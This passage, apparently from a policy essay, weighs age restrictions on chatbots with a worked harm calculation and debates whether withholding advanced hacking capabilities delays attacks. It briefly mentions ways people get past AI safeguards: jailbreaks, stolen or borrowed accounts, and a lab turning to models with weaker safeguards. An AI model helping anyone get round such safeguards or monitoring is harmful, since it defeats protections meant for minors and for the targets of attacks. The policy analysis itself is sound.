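Excluding minors from a chatbot can reduce total harm even if some of them move to a worse service. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot that does each minor one unit of harm excludes 100 of them. Of these, 50 stop using chatbots or move to a version made for teenagers, which is assumed to be harmless. Another 30 keep using the same chatbot through an adult's account, and 20 move to a less careful service. Total harm goes from 100 units to 30 plus whatever the less careful service does, so the exclusion makes things worse only if that service is more than 3.5 times as harmful per user. If 60 moved there, 10 stopped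 or chose the teen version, and the same 30 used an adult's account, the threshold would be about 1.17 times (70 ÷ 60).

This calculation leaves out what minors lose. For a general assistant, that includes help with schoolwork, so excluding them could reduce harm and still be bad policy.

### Is delay worth the burden?

AISI values the gap because it gives defenders time to prepare. Toh and Jain also accept that restricting access won't eliminate misuse, but they want developers to still be able to monitor users and revoke access. On this view, a control doesn't have to stop everyone to be useful. Many people won't bother to open a second account or learn an unfamiliar program, and those who do may leave evidence that helps a provider catch them.

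Critics reply that a determined attacker will make the effort, while honest users lose access or have to hand over their documents. Open-weight models also let defenders work without waiting for anyone's approval. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities, called this overstated, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

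Both sides can cite Zhipu, which gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities through distillation but then turned to models it thought had weaker safeguards. One provider's strong safeguards may therefore protect its own model without doing much to stop the attacker.

For hacking, the best evidence would be the dates of real attacks. If investigators found few attacks using Mythos-level abilities before November 2026 and many afterwards, that would suggest the restriction had delayed them. The case for the restriction would be stronger if, in the meantime, defenders had fixed the relevant flaws and users had installed the updates. If criminals had been using such abilities since the spring through stolen accounts or jailbreaks, the critics would have the better argument. Their argument would be stronger still if providers had also turned away defenders who later suffered attacks they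 could have prevented.

Researchers could use New York's law to find this out for minors. They could survey the same teenagers in New York and a neighbouring state before and after 1 January 2027, asking about all the chatbots they use and whose accounts they use. If New York's teenagers spent less time with companion chatbots overall, or moved to safer versions, that would support the restrictions. If they spent as much time as before, using borrowed accounts and services with weaker safeguards, the law would mainly have burdened the adults who had to prove their age.
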